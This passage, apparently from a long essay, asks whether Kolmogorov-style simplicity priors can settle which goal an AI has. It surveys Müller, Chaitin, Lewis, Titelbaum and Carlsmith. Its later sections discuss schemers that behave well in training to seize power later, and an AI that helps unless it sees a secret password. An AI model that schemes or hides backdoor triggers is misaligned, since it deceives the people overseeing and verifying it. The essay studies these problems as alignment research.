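So a walk that starts at M₁ has at least a 28% chance of never coming back. Since a walk can also get from any universal machine to any other, a standard result about random walks implies that every machine's long-run share is zero. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because it keeps producing slightly modified copies of itself.

These machines look contrived, and one might want to exclude them. Müller gives an example of a restricted set on which a stationary distribution does exist. He picks a universal machine U and a short string to serve as a reset word. Each machine in the set can behave in any way until the reset word appears in its input, and then it runs U on whatever follows. Random input eventually contains the reset word, so the walk keeps returning to the version of U with the reset rule. If the word has n bits, that version gets a weight of at least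 2^(−n).

A three-bit reset word gives U, the machine the designer picked, at least an eighth of the total weight. U need not be natural. Suppose U is U_bad and the reset word is 001. From the central machine, the bit 0 leads at least half the time to a machine that prints s, the million-bit string, without further input. The probability of s is then at least 1/16, even though the construction was supposed to make it negligible. To prevent this, someone would have to rule out U_bad first.

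Even where a stationary distribution exists, it might not rank machines as Müller hoped. He proves that the number of bits needed to translate between two machines limits the ratio of their weights. These limits allow U_bad's weight to be anywhere from about 2^(−1,000,000) times U_nice's weight to twice it.

### Renaming the outputs

Müller's second proof uses a renaming instead of the virus. A renaming is a computable rule that exchanges outputs one for one, such as swapping 0s and 1s. Applying the same renaming σ to the outputs of every machine does not change the walk, because if C imitates D after reading some bits, the renamed C imitates the renamed D after reading the same bits.

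Therefore, if a set of machines contains the renamed copy of every member, each machine has the same weight as its copy, and so each string has the same probability as its renamed version. For example, 10111 is as probable as 01000. Müller counts this as a success, because a preference between the two would have been a quirk of a single machine.

However, the set of all universal machines contains the renamed copies for every possible renaming, and renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others. All of these strings would have to be equally probable. Infinitely many equal probabilities add up to more than one unless each is zero, but a stationary distribution would have to give some strings a probability above zero, so no stationary distribution exists.

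Even a cleverly chosen smaller set of machines has the same problem. Müller proves that if a set of machines has a stationary distribution, then so does every renamed version of the set, with the weights carried over to the renamed machines. At most one of these sets could be the natural one, and the theory gives no way to tell which.

He then argues that no other method could do better. To measure the complexity of the exact state of a box of gas, for example, one must write it as a string, perhaps with all the positions first and then the velocities, or the other way round. The two formats are related by a renaming, but they can give the same gas different complexities. Since every method of removing the dependence on the machine will face this ambiguity, he thinks "all those attempts must fail".

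Planner-reward pairs have the same problem. A verifier has to write a pair as a string before any machine can measure it. The string could identify the exits in the maze by colour or by position, so even if everyone agreed on the machine, they would still have to agree on the format.

### How far Müller's claim is proved

Müller has proved that his walk fails on the set of all universal machines, and that no restricted set can be the only one on which it works. He argues from these results that all other methods must also fail, but he has not proved this. To do so, he would first have to define what counts as a method.

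His step about renaming supports a stronger result than the ones he states. A renaming leaves the length of every translation program unchanged, so no rule based only on which machines can imitate which, and how many bits that takes, can rank a machine above its renamed copies. For example, let σ swap s, a string of a million random bits, with the output of U_nice's shortest program. The renamed machine then has the shortest possible program for s, but its connections to other machines are exactly like those of U_nice. U_bad stood out because other machines needed far more bits to imitate it than it needed to imitate them. Here, U_nice and the renamed machine each need about a million bits to imitate the other, so neither stands out.

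The objection that this renaming is absurdly complicated, and that only simple renamings should count, depends on a reference machine for measuring how complicated a renaming is. A renaming does change complexities by no more than about the number of bits needed to describe it, but that number depends on the machine used to count it. The renamed machine would describe this renaming just as briefly as U_nice does, since a swap undoes itself.

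This result does not cover rules that consider something other than imitation, such as the number of parts in a machine. Müller's argument about formats still gives a reason to doubt them, because somebody has to decide how to read a machine's output off its tape. Leike calls Müller's attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful" and treats the search as open. He suggests that his own bad machines could guide the search as examples that a good definition should exclude.

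Müller himself gave up the search, and in *Law without law* (2019) he says that there can be no correct machine, and no clever average over machines, "as a matter of principle". He connects this with Goodman's riddle about "grue". He also proves that certain renamings, which preserve the length of every string and the order in which its bits arrive, leave the set of all universal priors unchanged, although they change its individual members. Such a renaming can still turn one particular random string into a string of zeros, by flipping a bit wherever that string has a 1. This is part of his case for asserting only what holds on every machine. Under that rule, a verifier can reach very few verdicts, as the green exit example showed.

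He defends the rule by comparison with quantum theory. In an invented conversation, a physicist brought up on Newton complains that a theory ought to predict what a particle will do, not just give probabilities. A quantum physicist answers that nature doesn't contain enough structure to settle it, and is then shocked to meet someone who says the same about the probabilities. The comparison makes the position easier to understand, but quantum theory was accepted because it predicted exact frequencies, and a verifier who says there is no fact about which goal is simpler has no similar success.

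### Short translations in both directions

A more modest proposal is to limit the length of the programs needed to translate between the chosen machine and a trusted one. Leike credits Hutter with suggesting in 2005 that the trusted machine should be able to imitate the chosen one with a short program, and adds that the chosen machine should also be able to imitate the trusted one with a short program.

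Leike and Hutter objected that somebody still has to choose the trusted machine. Looking instead for a large family of machines that can all imitate one another using short programs does not settle the choice, even if one such family contains most of the languages that people have invented. Renaming every machine in that family produces another family whose translation programs have exactly the same lengths, but in which different strings are simple, so the lengths cannot show which family is natural. A verifier could prefer the family that contains Python and LISP because people use those languages, but that reason comes from human usage rather than mathematics.

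The requirement also fails to exclude languages rigged to favour simple policies, as Leike and Hutter's table of compiler sizes showed for a machine that makes AIXI do nothing. Under the survival condition, a limit of 200 bits in total would fix only verdicts about goals with a lead of more than 200 bits, so it would not settle the 12-bit dispute about the green exit.

### The smallest machines

Another idea is to use the smallest universal machine anyone can find, on the grounds that a tiny machine has no room for hidden biases. Gregory Chaitin, a founder of algorithmic information theory, built a universal machine from a version of LISP, a programming language whose programs are nested lists. He wanted the constants in his theorems to be specific numbers.

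One of those theorems sets an upper bound on the complexity of a string x in terms of its length. A program can include x by writing each bit twice and marking the end with two unequal bits. In *How to Run Algorithmic Information Theory on a Computer*, the instructions for reading this format take twenty characters, or 140 bits at 7 bits per character. The complexity of x is therefore at most twice its length plus 140. The fourth version of *The Limits of Mathematics* gives the same bound.

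For a 20-bit string this gives a limit of 180 bits, most of it overhead. The overhead cancels when two goals use the same format, but it matters when the description of one goal can use a feature built into the machine and the description of the other has to define its own. Chaitin's revisions give some idea of the size of such effects, since the book version of *The Limits of Mathematics* has the same theorem with a constant of 469 instead of 140.

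The character code is also a choice. In a lecture course, also titled *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin counts 8 bits per character, which would make the same twenty characters 160 bits. If one goal's description is ten characters longer than another's, the prior odds against it are 2^70 to 1 under the 7-bit code and 2^80 to 1 under the 8-bit code. The goals keep the same order, but the verifier's odds change by a factor of about a thousand.

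*Very Simple Chaitin Machines for Concrete AIT* cites John Tromp's binary lambda calculus, whose programs are written in bits rather than characters. The bits encode functions using only three constructions: 00 begins a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of ones followed by a zero refers to an input, with more ones for inputs of functions further out.

This language is about as minimal as a language can be, but its design still affects which functions count as simplest. Programmers in this style usually represent "true" as a function that takes two inputs and returns the first, and "false" as one that returns the second. "True" is then 0000110 (seven bits) and "false" is 000010 (six bits). The simplicity prior therefore makes "false" twice as probable as "true", only because the language gives the nearest input the shortest name. A language that numbered inputs from the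 outside would be just as small and would make "true" more probable. A one-bit difference can be enough to reverse a judgement about whether an AI has a goal or its negative.

Enthusiasts for small languages often compare self-interpreters, programs that let a language run its own programs. A designer can easily make a self-interpreter short, so a short one is weak evidence that a language is simple by its own standards. For another purpose, Müller defines a machine that runs itself on the rest of its input if the first bit is 0, and runs some universal machine U on the rest if the first bit is 1. This machine needs only one bit to imitate itself, whatever U is. If U is the rigged machine, the million-bit string has a two-bit program.

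Counting the machine's complete rules would be a better test, because U_bad has a million random bits in its rules and would fail. But a machine rigged towards doing nothing, or towards the colour green, needs only a short extra rule and might pass. One would also have to choose a notation for the rules and decide whether to count states, symbols or bits.

If everybody agreed to use one particular small machine, that would fix a complete ranking of goals by simplicity, although no program could compute it in general. The ranking would depend on that agreement, because smallness alone doesn't single out one language. It excludes languages with long special rules but leaves many tiny ones. Their rankings can differ by a few bits on a goal and its negative, and by more on goals that are easier to describe with different built-in features.

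### Treating reward and punishment alike

Mathematicians often justify a choice by symmetry. For example, if nothing distinguishes the two sides of a coin, both should have the same probability. Samuel Alexander and Marcus Hutter applied this idea to Legg and Hutter's intelligence score in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021). They allow environments to give negative rewards, and ask whether an agent that reliably receives them should have a negative score. They prove that some universal machines assign complexities with the required symmetries, and that scores on these machines are symmetric around zero, so an agent that ignores its rewards scores zero.

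*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) explains why these properties go together. The dual of an agent acts as that agent would if every reward had the opposite sign. An agent is self-dual if swapping rewards and punishments makes no difference to what it does. The paper proves that a weighted intelligence score gives every self-dual agent zero if and only if it always gives an agent's dual the negative of the agent's own score.

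The proof is short. Toss a coin at the start and follow either π or its dual for ever. The resulting agent is self-dual, so if self-dual agents score zero, then

½Υ(π) + ½Υ(dual of π) = 0,

and the dual's score must be −Υ(π). In the other direction, a self-dual agent's score has to equal its own negative, and only zero does.

Symmetry does exclude some rigging. Leike and Hutter described a measure that gives nearly the top score to an agent that does nothing. That agent ignores its rewards, so it scores zero on any symmetric measure. But a designer can still rig a symmetric measure to favour a slightly more complicated agent, such as one that sits still if its first reward is positive and keeps moving if it is negative. The designer gives nearly all the weight to two environments. One starts with a small reward, then rewards sitting still and punishes moving. The other starts with a small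 punishment, then rewards moving and punishes sitting still. The measure is symmetric, and the favoured agent does almost perfectly in both environments.

For goals, symmetry has a less welcome effect. Suppose that the first bit of every program determines a sign. If the bit is 0, the machine outputs the planner-reward pair (p, R) that the rest of the program describes on U, and if it is 1, the machine outputs the sign-reversed pair (−p, −R). Any program for one pair becomes a program for the other when its first bit changes, so both have a complexity of

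1 + min[K_U(p, R), K_U(−p, −R)].

In an ordinary reasonable language, Armstrong and Mindermann's result allows a pair and its sign-reversed version to differ in complexity by up to c bits. Here the two are equally complex. Both also fit the same behaviour, so they remain equally probable however long the verifier watches. A machine that tried to serve a person while considering only these two pairs would expect every action to do as much harm as good.

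Alexander and Hutter also consider the absolute value of the intelligence score, under which an agent that reliably attracts punishment is just as intelligent as one that reliably earns rewards. That may be a sensible measure of competence, but it discards the sign of the score, which a verifier needs to know whether an AI is trying to help people or hurt them.

One could restore the sign by applying the symmetry to reward functions but not to planners. R and −R would then be equally simple, while a planner that pursues its reward would have a shorter description than one that avoids it. This difference between planners is an assumption about agents, which the symmetry between reward and punishment does not support. The assumption seems reasonable, since most things we think of as agents are better than chance at getting what they want.

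So a symmetric language gives each goal and its negative the same complexity, but it doesn't determine whether "green" is simpler than "left". One can add the sign bit to any language, including either verifier's vocabulary in the maze example. If both exits' reward functions take the same number of bits to negate, the 12-bit lead remains.

### Weakness instead of length

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits the evidence, roughly the one that applies to the most cases, regardless of its length. In his chess example, one could describe the game by listing every possible match, with each entry true of only one match, or by stating rules that hold in all of them. Someone who worked out the rules would understand the game, while someone who memorised the list would be a mimic.

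A hypothesis's weakness, meaning how much it allows, is not determined by the length of its description, so the weakest hypothesis need not be the shortest. Bennett claims to prove that, in his setting, choosing the weakest hypothesis is necessary and sufficient for the best possible generalisation from examples, and that choosing the shortest is not necessary. He also reports experiments in which choosing by weakness did substantially better than choosing by description length. If the set of basic statements is finite, a computer can find the weakest hypothesis, which is an advantage over Kolmogorov complexity because that is uncomputable.

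He also claims that weakness is objective, but a count of cases depends on how the vocabulary divides them up. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024), a later work that uses the same measure, makes this dependence explicit. It defines the weakness of a statement as the size of its extension within a fixed language, and describes the result as a signature in the agent's own vocabulary.

A simplified count for the maze agent shows how the hypothesis that weakness favours can depend on the vocabulary. Suppose a vocabulary distinguishes sixteen colours and two sides, giving 32 kinds of exit. "The agent goes to a green exit" covers two of these kinds, one for each side. "The agent goes to an exit on the left" covers sixteen, one for each colour, so weakness favours left. Now suppose another vocabulary distinguishes only green from not green, but has sixteen directions, including left. "Green" then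 covers sixteen kinds and "left" covers two, so weakness favours green. Dividing the colours or directions more finely can make the imbalance arbitrarily large.

Weakness also has trouble with planner-reward pairs. Bennett's hypotheses fit the same past but predict different futures, and weakness is used to choose between them. Two pairs compatible with the same policy predict the same behaviour in every situation, so they are equally weak if one counts the behaviour each pair allows. Bennett recognises that equivalent sets of rules can differ in how widely each rule applies. One could compare the rules inside each pair that way instead, but someone would then have to decide what counts as one rule.

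Within a fixed vocabulary, weakness can therefore rank goals that predict different behaviour, and a computer can work out the ranking. But weakness gives no mathematical reason to prefer one vocabulary to another. Bennett replies that AIXI's results depend on the choice of machine only because an interpreter sits between the agent's program and reality. He treats the agent as part of the world and the universe as the single machine on which everything runs. If he is right, the vocabulary would have to come from physics.

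## The view that the structure of the world singles out a language

Others besides Bennett look to physics for a vocabulary. Many philosophers think that some words mark real divisions between things while others group unlike things together, and that people should measure simplicity only in the first kind. If they are right, a verifier who counted bits in the wrong language would be making a mistake about the world, even if nobody had rigged the language.

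### Green and grue

The standard argument that something has to favour certain words comes from Goodman. In his definition, as Warren (2021) gives it, a thing is grue if it is green and was observed before a certain time t, or if it is blue and was not observed before t. Let t be the start of 2030. Every emerald observed so far is green, and so is also grue. People who expect emeralds to go on being green think that the first one dug up in 2030 will be green, while people who expect them to go on being grue think that it will be blue.

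Goodman answered the objection that "grue" has a date in its definition by showing that whether a word needs one depends on which words are taken as basic. He defined a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", as "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen". Similarity depends on the basic words too. A green emerald dug up in 2029 and a blue one dug up in 2030 have different colours, but both are grue.

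Goodman's own answer was to look at past usage. People have made many successful predictions using "green" and none using "grue", so only "green" is entrenched. A verifier could likewise prefer goals with well-established names, such as honesty or greed. But the two verifiers in the maze example have different histories of usage, since colour terms are entrenched in image recognition and terms for sides are entrenched in navigation.

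A long-established word can also fail to pick out anything real. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, gives the example of a chemist in the late eighteenth century, when Lavoisier had just introduced "oxygen". Chemists had used "phlogiston" for much longer, but that was no reason to think that phlogiston was the real substance. An AI might similarly have goals for which people have no established word.

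### Natural properties

David Lewis proposed that some words fit the structure of the world better than others. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous. Any two things then share infinitely many properties, so sharing a property does not make them alike. But he adds that a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share one resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones that matter to what things can cause. Perfectly natural properties are the kind that basic physics discovers, such as electric charge. Others are natural to lesser degrees.

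Lewis needed this distinction to explain what a law of nature is. He thought the laws are the regularities in the best system of truths about the world, the one that best balances simplicity against information. But anyone can make a system S look simple, however complicated it is, by inventing a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where S is true. The single sentence "everything is F" then implies all of S. This is like choosing a machine that has a one-bit program for a favoured string. Lewis's solution is to compare systems only when their basic words refer to perfectly natural properties.

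The same rule can rank goals. Suppose a verifier is trying to find out whether the maze agent wants green exits or grue exits. All runs before 2030 fit both. In the vocabulary of physics, "green" is roughly a range of wavelengths, which might take 60 bits to specify. "Grue" needs that range, another 60 bits for blue, and a test of whether anyone saw the exit before 2030, which would take at least 40 more. The description of "green" is therefore at least 100 bits shorter, so the simplicity prior favours it by at least about 10^30 to 1. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to accept the same figures.

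Fixing the basic words still leaves part of the language open. Lewis admits that it is still difficult to say what makes one formulation simpler than another in a given vocabulary. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, points out that the account becomes trivial again unless one also restricts the connectives, the words such as "and" and "not" that join basic words together. He suggests that a follower of Lewis could treat some logical operations as natural too.

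### Desires that fit equally well

Lewis applied natural properties to minds as well, and his argument anticipated Armstrong and Mindermann's by 34 years. In his simplified account, an interpretation of a person consists of C, which gives a probability to each possible world, and V, which scores how desirable each world is. The interpretation fits if, whatever evidence the person received, they would do something that C and V rank at least as high as any alternative.

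Now take two possible worlds in which the person has the same evidence and behaves in the same way. Lewis shows that an interpreter can swap the probabilities and scores of these worlds without affecting the fit. For example, suppose the worlds differ only in whether things the person never sees are pleasant or horrible:

| Things never seen | Sensible interpretation | Perverse interpretation |
|---|---|---|
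| Pleasant | probability 9%, score 10 | probability 1%, score −10 |
| Horrible | probability 1%, score −10 | probability 9%, score 10 |

In both interpretations, the two worlds have a total probability of 10% and a probability-weighted average score of 8. Only these figures affect what the person should do. The perverse interpretation therefore fits all the same behaviour, although it describes someone who expects hidden horrors and likes them.

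To exclude such interpretations, Lewis adds principles of charity, which require the interpreter to attribute beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the subject's life. These principles include a presumption in favour of natural properties, so an interpreter should say that a person wants a long life, without adding a strange exception for people born on Mondays.

Lewis uses the same presumption to answer a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. "Quaddition" gives the same results as addition for small numbers, but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers is above some limit. The puzzle is why we should say that a pupil who has only ever worked with small numbers means to add rather than to quadd. Lewis replies that quadding is "worse by a disjunction", since it requires doing different things in different cases, so we should presume that the pupil means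 to add. A person can intend to quadd, but only by saying or thinking something that fits badly with interpreting them as adding.

An AI that helps people unless it sees a secret password is a little like the person who intends to quadd. Lewis's test of fit covers what an agent would do given any evidence, so the AI's response to the password counts against the default interpretation that it simply wants to help, even if no verifier has found the password.

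Lewis thinks that the naturalness of what an agent is said to desire partly determines whether the agent has that desire, so he treats the presumption as more than a useful guess about minds. An interpretationist who agrees can answer the earlier worry that a new description language might change what an agent wants. They can say that interpreters may use any language, but the best interpretation is the one that scores best in the language that the world's structure singles out.

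### Honesty in the vocabulary of physics

Grue was an easy case because its definition contained the definition of green. With goals such as honesty and profit, neither definition contains the other. Defining honesty in terms of particles would require first defining speech, belief and the relation between them, and defining profit would require first defining money, ownership and law. Nobody has written either definition in these terms, so nobody knows which is shorter.

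In a 1984 paper that Williams quotes, Lewis accepted that long chains of definitions connect basic physics to cats, pencils and puddles, and that the chains to really unnatural properties are much longer. Williams takes this to mean that a property's naturalness depends on the length of its shortest definition in perfectly natural terms. He notes that Kolmogorov complexity could replace a simple count of connectives without affecting his argument. He also mentions Theodore Sider's doubt that everyday properties have finite definitions of this kind.

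Long definitions are a serious problem when each extra bit halves the prior. Suppose that "helping the user" and "getting the user's approval" each take about ten billion bits to define starting from physics. If the two lengths differ by only one part in a million, the difference is 10,000 bits. The prior would then favour the goal with the shorter definition by 2^10,000 to 1, but nobody could say which goal that was.

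A defender can reply that the two goals' descriptions share much of this length. Both goals mention the user, so both descriptions can use the same definition of "user", and only the parts that differ would affect the odds. This makes the comparison less hopeless, but those parts still have to distinguish being better off from being pleased, which people have not managed to do in physical terms.

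Even the maze exits are hard to compare. If the maze exists only in software, its green exit is a number in a computer's memory that the program displays as green. A definition in terms of physics would have to describe the memory, the program and perhaps the screen, rather than reflected green light, and it is not obvious whether the definition of "green" or "left" would be shorter.

### Words that refer to numbers

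Williams argues that Lewis's rule can also select absurd interpretations. He assumes that the correct interpretation of a language is the simplest one that makes true all the sentences that speakers find too obvious to question. Leon Henkin proved in 1949 that any consistent set of sentences has a model, which is an assignment of objects and meanings that makes them all true. The objects can be anything, as long as there are the right number of them.

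If the speakers of a language say only that something is a dog and that something is not a dog, an interpretation can make both sentences true without referring to animals. Its only objects are the numbers 0 and 1, and "dog" applies to 0. Williams applies the same method to everything that people find obvious, assuming that none of it requires infinitely many things. Each word then applies to a finite list of numbers, so the whole interpretation has some finite length, m.

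The numerical interpretation mentions only numbers, so its length m does not depend on physics, but the length of the ordinary interpretation does. In a world just like ours down to the level of quarks, but where quarks consist of smaller particles, and those of smaller particles still, life would be the same as here, but each additional layer would make the definition of "dog" longer. With enough layers, the ordinary interpretation would be longer than m, and Lewis's rule would select the numerical one, which means that people in that world would be referring to numbers when they called each other by name.

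Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean. He adds that ours might be one, since nobody knows how the two lengths compare here. Even if it is not, he argues, we would have no good reason to be confident that our words refer to people and dogs. He concludes that Lewis's remedy may be "worse than the disease".

Lewis's rule does work against some other absurd interpretations. If someone swaps "Billy" with "the Taj Mahal" throughout the ordinary interpretation and adjusts every predicate to match, the same sentences remain true. But the obvious way to describe the swapped interpretation is to describe the ordinary one and then add the swap, which makes the description longer. Kokotajlo similarly described degenerate pairs as the intended pair plus a wrapper. Henkin's method does not start from the ordinary interpretation, so it avoids this extra length.

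Williams's argument is about words and applies only partly to goals. Every planner-reward pair has to produce the agent's behaviour, so additional layers of physics would lengthen all of them. But the indifferent pair needs only a description of the behaviour, while a pair with a goal such as honesty may also need a definition of honesty. Describing the behaviour of the model with 8 billion weights takes at most about 128 billion bits, not counting the physical description of its inputs and outputs. If defining honesty took more than that, the indifferent pair would be simpler, and the verifier would have to conclude that the model wants nothing.

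#### Natural properties at a larger scale

One way out is to say that some everyday properties are perfectly natural too. Adding layers beneath the quarks would then make no difference to the length of the definition of "dog". Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, calls this approach "macronaturalism" and lists it as the first of three ways to make Lewis's view credible. He regards it as a large commitment, because people would have to accept new basic features of the world to solve a problem about meaning. He allows that it would be a smaller one for philosophers who already believe in such features for other reasons, such as explaining causation.

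Allowing larger-scale properties makes the choice of language depend more on circumstances. *green emeralds grue diamonds*, a LessWrong post, imagines a planet with green suns and a blue sun, where diamonds glow green until the blue sun appears and then glow blue. The inhabitants find "grue" a useful basic word and "bleen" ridiculous, but on another planet with different suns, "bleen" is the useful word. If this kind of usefulness makes a property natural, a verifier has to know which surroundings count. An agent trained in one environment and released into another could have two natural vocabularies.

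It also becomes harder to tell natural properties from those that happen to interest people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes an opposing view, on which people who believe in naturalness mistake human concerns for features of the world. Philosophers who give up perfectly natural properties can still keep some of what Lewis built on them. In *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, Eddon and Meacham (2015) look for versions of his account of laws that don't use these properties, and propose changing his other accounts in the same way.

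Something other than naturalness may fix the meaning of moral words. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams (2018) tries to explain why "wrong" keeps a stable meaning across communities that use it differently. His explanation combines a theory of interpretation with assumptions about what is right and reasonable. A verifier might treat "honest" similarly, but would then rely on what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, so the structure of the world would no longer determine the language by itself.

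### Finding out which properties are natural

Even if the world has a preferred vocabulary, a verifier has to find out what it is, and Titelbaum argues that evidence alone is not enough to do so. He first supposes that evidence can objectively favour one hypothesis over another without proving or refuting either. For example, learning that a random whole number from 1 to 10 is at most 5 favours the hypothesis that it is odd over the hypothesis that it is from 4 to 7. Three of the five remaining numbers are odd, and only two are in that range.

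A method that looks only at the form of sentences must treat two hypotheses alike if swapping some predicates turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence unchanged. In the maze, for example, the evidence is that every exit the agent chose was green and on the left. Swapping the words "green" and "left" turns "the agent wants green exits" into "the agent wants left exits", but the evidence stays the same.

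Titelbaum proves that we can always construct a language with such a swap if the evidence and the two hypotheses are logically independent. Like Müller's renaming argument, this shows that we cannot make the choice from form alone. Any method that favours one of the hypotheses must favour some properties over others before there is any evidence.

Lewis's natural properties could provide that preference, but the verifier would need a list of them. If people have to learn the list from evidence, they must already have a list to tell which one the evidence favours. Working out the list and the verdict together does not remove this circularity. The combined procedure still takes in evidence and gives a verdict, so Titelbaum's proof applies to it too.

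Perhaps people could start with a rough list and adjust it until it agreed with their other judgements. Titelbaum asks whether everyone with the same evidence would reach the same list from any starting point. If not, the result depends partly on where they started. If so, the procedure itself must treat green and grue differently, and that difference needs a justification.

Lewis thought that physicists discover laws and natural properties together. They accepted the "colours" of quarks, for instance, because they could not find satisfactory laws without them. Titelbaum grants that people may approach the truth as new evidence arrives, even from a bad start. This is a reasonable hope in physics, where rival lists of natural properties lead to different predictions that experiments can test. The verifier can borrow the physicists' list, but that list does not include honesty. Watching the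 agent will not help to extend the list if the rival goals predict the same behaviour.

Some philosophers would say that people can recognise natural properties by reason or intuition. Titelbaum doubts this, because confident judgements of this kind have often been wrong. Aristotle's followers thought lifeless things naturally move in straight lines below the Moon and in circles above it, and they did not find the division strange. "Odourless" seems a simple property, but the chemicals humans can smell have almost nothing else in common.

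Others would accept that evidence favours some hypotheses even though nobody can tell which. An interpretationist could accept this, since there may be facts about what an agent wants that nobody knows, but a verifier who has to give reasons for a verdict could not. Titelbaum's own objection is that Copernicus's followers were able to tell that the evidence favoured their theory over Ptolemy's without having the true list of basic properties, since they were badly mistaken about the basic properties of the heavens.

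*The New Riddle of Induction*, another LessWrong post, takes a middle position. It argues that there is a neutral perspective on colour, and that an agent can have good reason to think it has that perspective without being certain. But the agent needs prior probabilities to judge this, and Titelbaum's question is where those come from.

Titelbaum himself prefers to give up the idea that evidence alone favours one hypothesis over another. He thinks evidence does so only relative to something a person brings to it, such as a language or a set of prior probabilities. Two people with the same evidence can then disagree without either being irrational. On this view, the verifier with the colour vocabulary and the verifier with the position vocabulary could both be reasoning well, and the structure of the world would not determine which vocabulary they should use.

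## The view that the system's own representations supply the language

The verifier has not found a vocabulary in mathematics or physics, but the AI may already contain one. A trained neural network turns each input into patterns of internal activity, and researchers can sometimes match these patterns to things such as colours, places or people. A verifier could measure a goal's length in these internal concepts instead of in Python or in the terms of physics. The two verifiers who disagreed about the green exit would then examine the same network to find out whether "green" or "left" is simpler for the agent to represent, and neither would have to choose a vocabulary.

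The idea is somewhat intuitive. An agent that has never needed the concept "bleen" probably doesn't want bleen exits, even if some language has a short word for that concept.

### Three quantities called simplicity

Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, separates several things that people mean when they call a network's goal simple. The essay is part of *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training will produce schemers, which are models that behave well during training in order to gain power later. One argument that it will is that a great many goals could motivate scheming, so training has more chances to find a simple one. How strong this is depends on which quantity "simple" refers to:

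- Re-writing simplicity is the length of the program one would need to write out the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses this notion, which is close to Kolmogorov complexity.
- Parameter simplicity is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, that it uses to encode the algorithm.
- Selection simplicity is how little work training has to do to arrive at the goal.

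A goal that is simple to describe in a programming language can be complex in a network's own representations, and vice versa. "Go to the exit with a prime number on it" is short in Python, but a network trained on pictures might need many parameters to test for primes, and training might never find the goal. "Go to the exit with a cat on it" would take a very long Python program, but a network that already recognises cats needs few extra parameters to represent it.

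Carlsmith mostly works with parameter simplicity, because it avoids rewriting the network in an arbitrary language and because parameters are limited during training. Carlsmith leaves open how to measure it. Selection simplicity is the least useful of the three for a verifier who wants a reason to think a goal probable, since a goal that training easily reaches is just one that was already probable.

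### What a goal costs once the network has the concept

To estimate how many parameters a simpler goal could save, Carlsmith starts from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI language model with roughly a trillion parameters. He assumes that at most 1% of them store concepts as complex as honesty and that the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, so each takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal took only one parameter would save at most 999,999, or about a millionth of the network.

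Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it. The comparison should count only the extra parameters needed to turn a concept the network already has into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent. But if a network already has both concepts, it isn't obvious why making wabi-sabi the goal should take more extra parameters than making pleasure the goal.

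Pointing to a more complex concept could take more parameters if the network kept its concepts in something like a numbered database, with the simpler ones first. In Carlsmith's illustration, pleasure is entry 15 and wabi-sabi is entry 125,355. Those numbers take 4 and 17 bits in binary. If the database held 2^50 concepts, no entry number would need more than 50 bits, so at one parameter per bit, an average goal would take at most 50 more parameters than the simplest. That is one twenty-billionth of the network's parameters. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be very small.

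A difference that takes up a tiny share of a network's capacity can still be decisive for a verifier who uses the simplicity prior. A difference of 50 bits corresponds to odds of about 10^15 to 1, and the 13 bits between pleasure and wabi-sabi correspond to odds of about 8,000 to 1. Converting a parameter count into odds requires deciding how many bits of prior probability each parameter is worth. Fifty parameters are 50 bits at one bit each, but 800 bits if each stores 16 bits and all of them count. The 13-bit figure also depends on the order of the database, and an analyst who sorted it differently could put wabi-sabi at entry 15.

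The comparison also assumes that the network stores its goal separately. Hubinger's analysis adds together the complexity of the network's world model, optimisation procedure and goal, and lets only the goal vary. Carlsmith doubts that real networks separate these parts so cleanly, because a schemer has to reason about when to behave and when to defect, and that reasoning may need its own parameters. The assumption is more serious for a verifier, because anyone who fixes the optimisation procedure in advance has already decided which parts of the behaviour come from that procedure and which come from the goal.

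### Whether training favours simple functions

Carlsmith's preferred reason for expecting training to favour simplicity is that an algorithm that uses few parameters leaves the rest free for other tasks, which should improve the network's performance. The network may also be biased towards simplicity before training begins. Developers start with random parameters, and if most random settings compute simple functions, training is more likely to arrive at one.

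Carlsmith cites work by Mingard from 2020 and 2021 that reports a bias of this second kind. One experiment used a fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, to represent functions from many yes-or-no inputs to a single yes-or-no output. The measure of simplicity was Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the new patterns that appear as one reads a string from left to right, much as file-compression software does. When the parameters were random, simpler functions came up more often. A network with seven inputs has 128 combinations of inputs and therefore 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38. If random parameters made all of these equally probable, nobody would ever expect to see the function that always answers "no".

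Mingard connects the finding with a theorem, the Levin bound, which states that the probability of a function f under random parameters is at most 2^(−K(f)), up to a constant factor. Carlsmith suspects that the theorem is nearly trivial, because "simple" may mean no more than "probable under random parameters". Ebtekar and colleagues made the same point about starting probabilities in general. Mingard maintains that the bound is not trivial, and Carlsmith admits to not yet understanding why. The objection does not apply to the Lempel-Ziv result, because that measure does not depend on the network's own distribution.

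But the measure still depends on a format. If the 128 input combinations are listed in counting order, the function that copies its first input produces 64 zeros and then 64 ones. In a shuffled order, its outputs look random, although the network hasn't changed. Counting order is a sensible convention, but people had to choose it. Functions of a few yes-or-no inputs are also far removed from the goals of a language model.

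### Evidence about a goal, or a standard for one

If training does favour simple functions, a verifier could treat this as evidence about which goal a particular agent has learned. Alternatively, the verifier could use simplicity as a standard, and define what an agent wants as whichever compatible goal is simplest when expressed in the agent's own representations.

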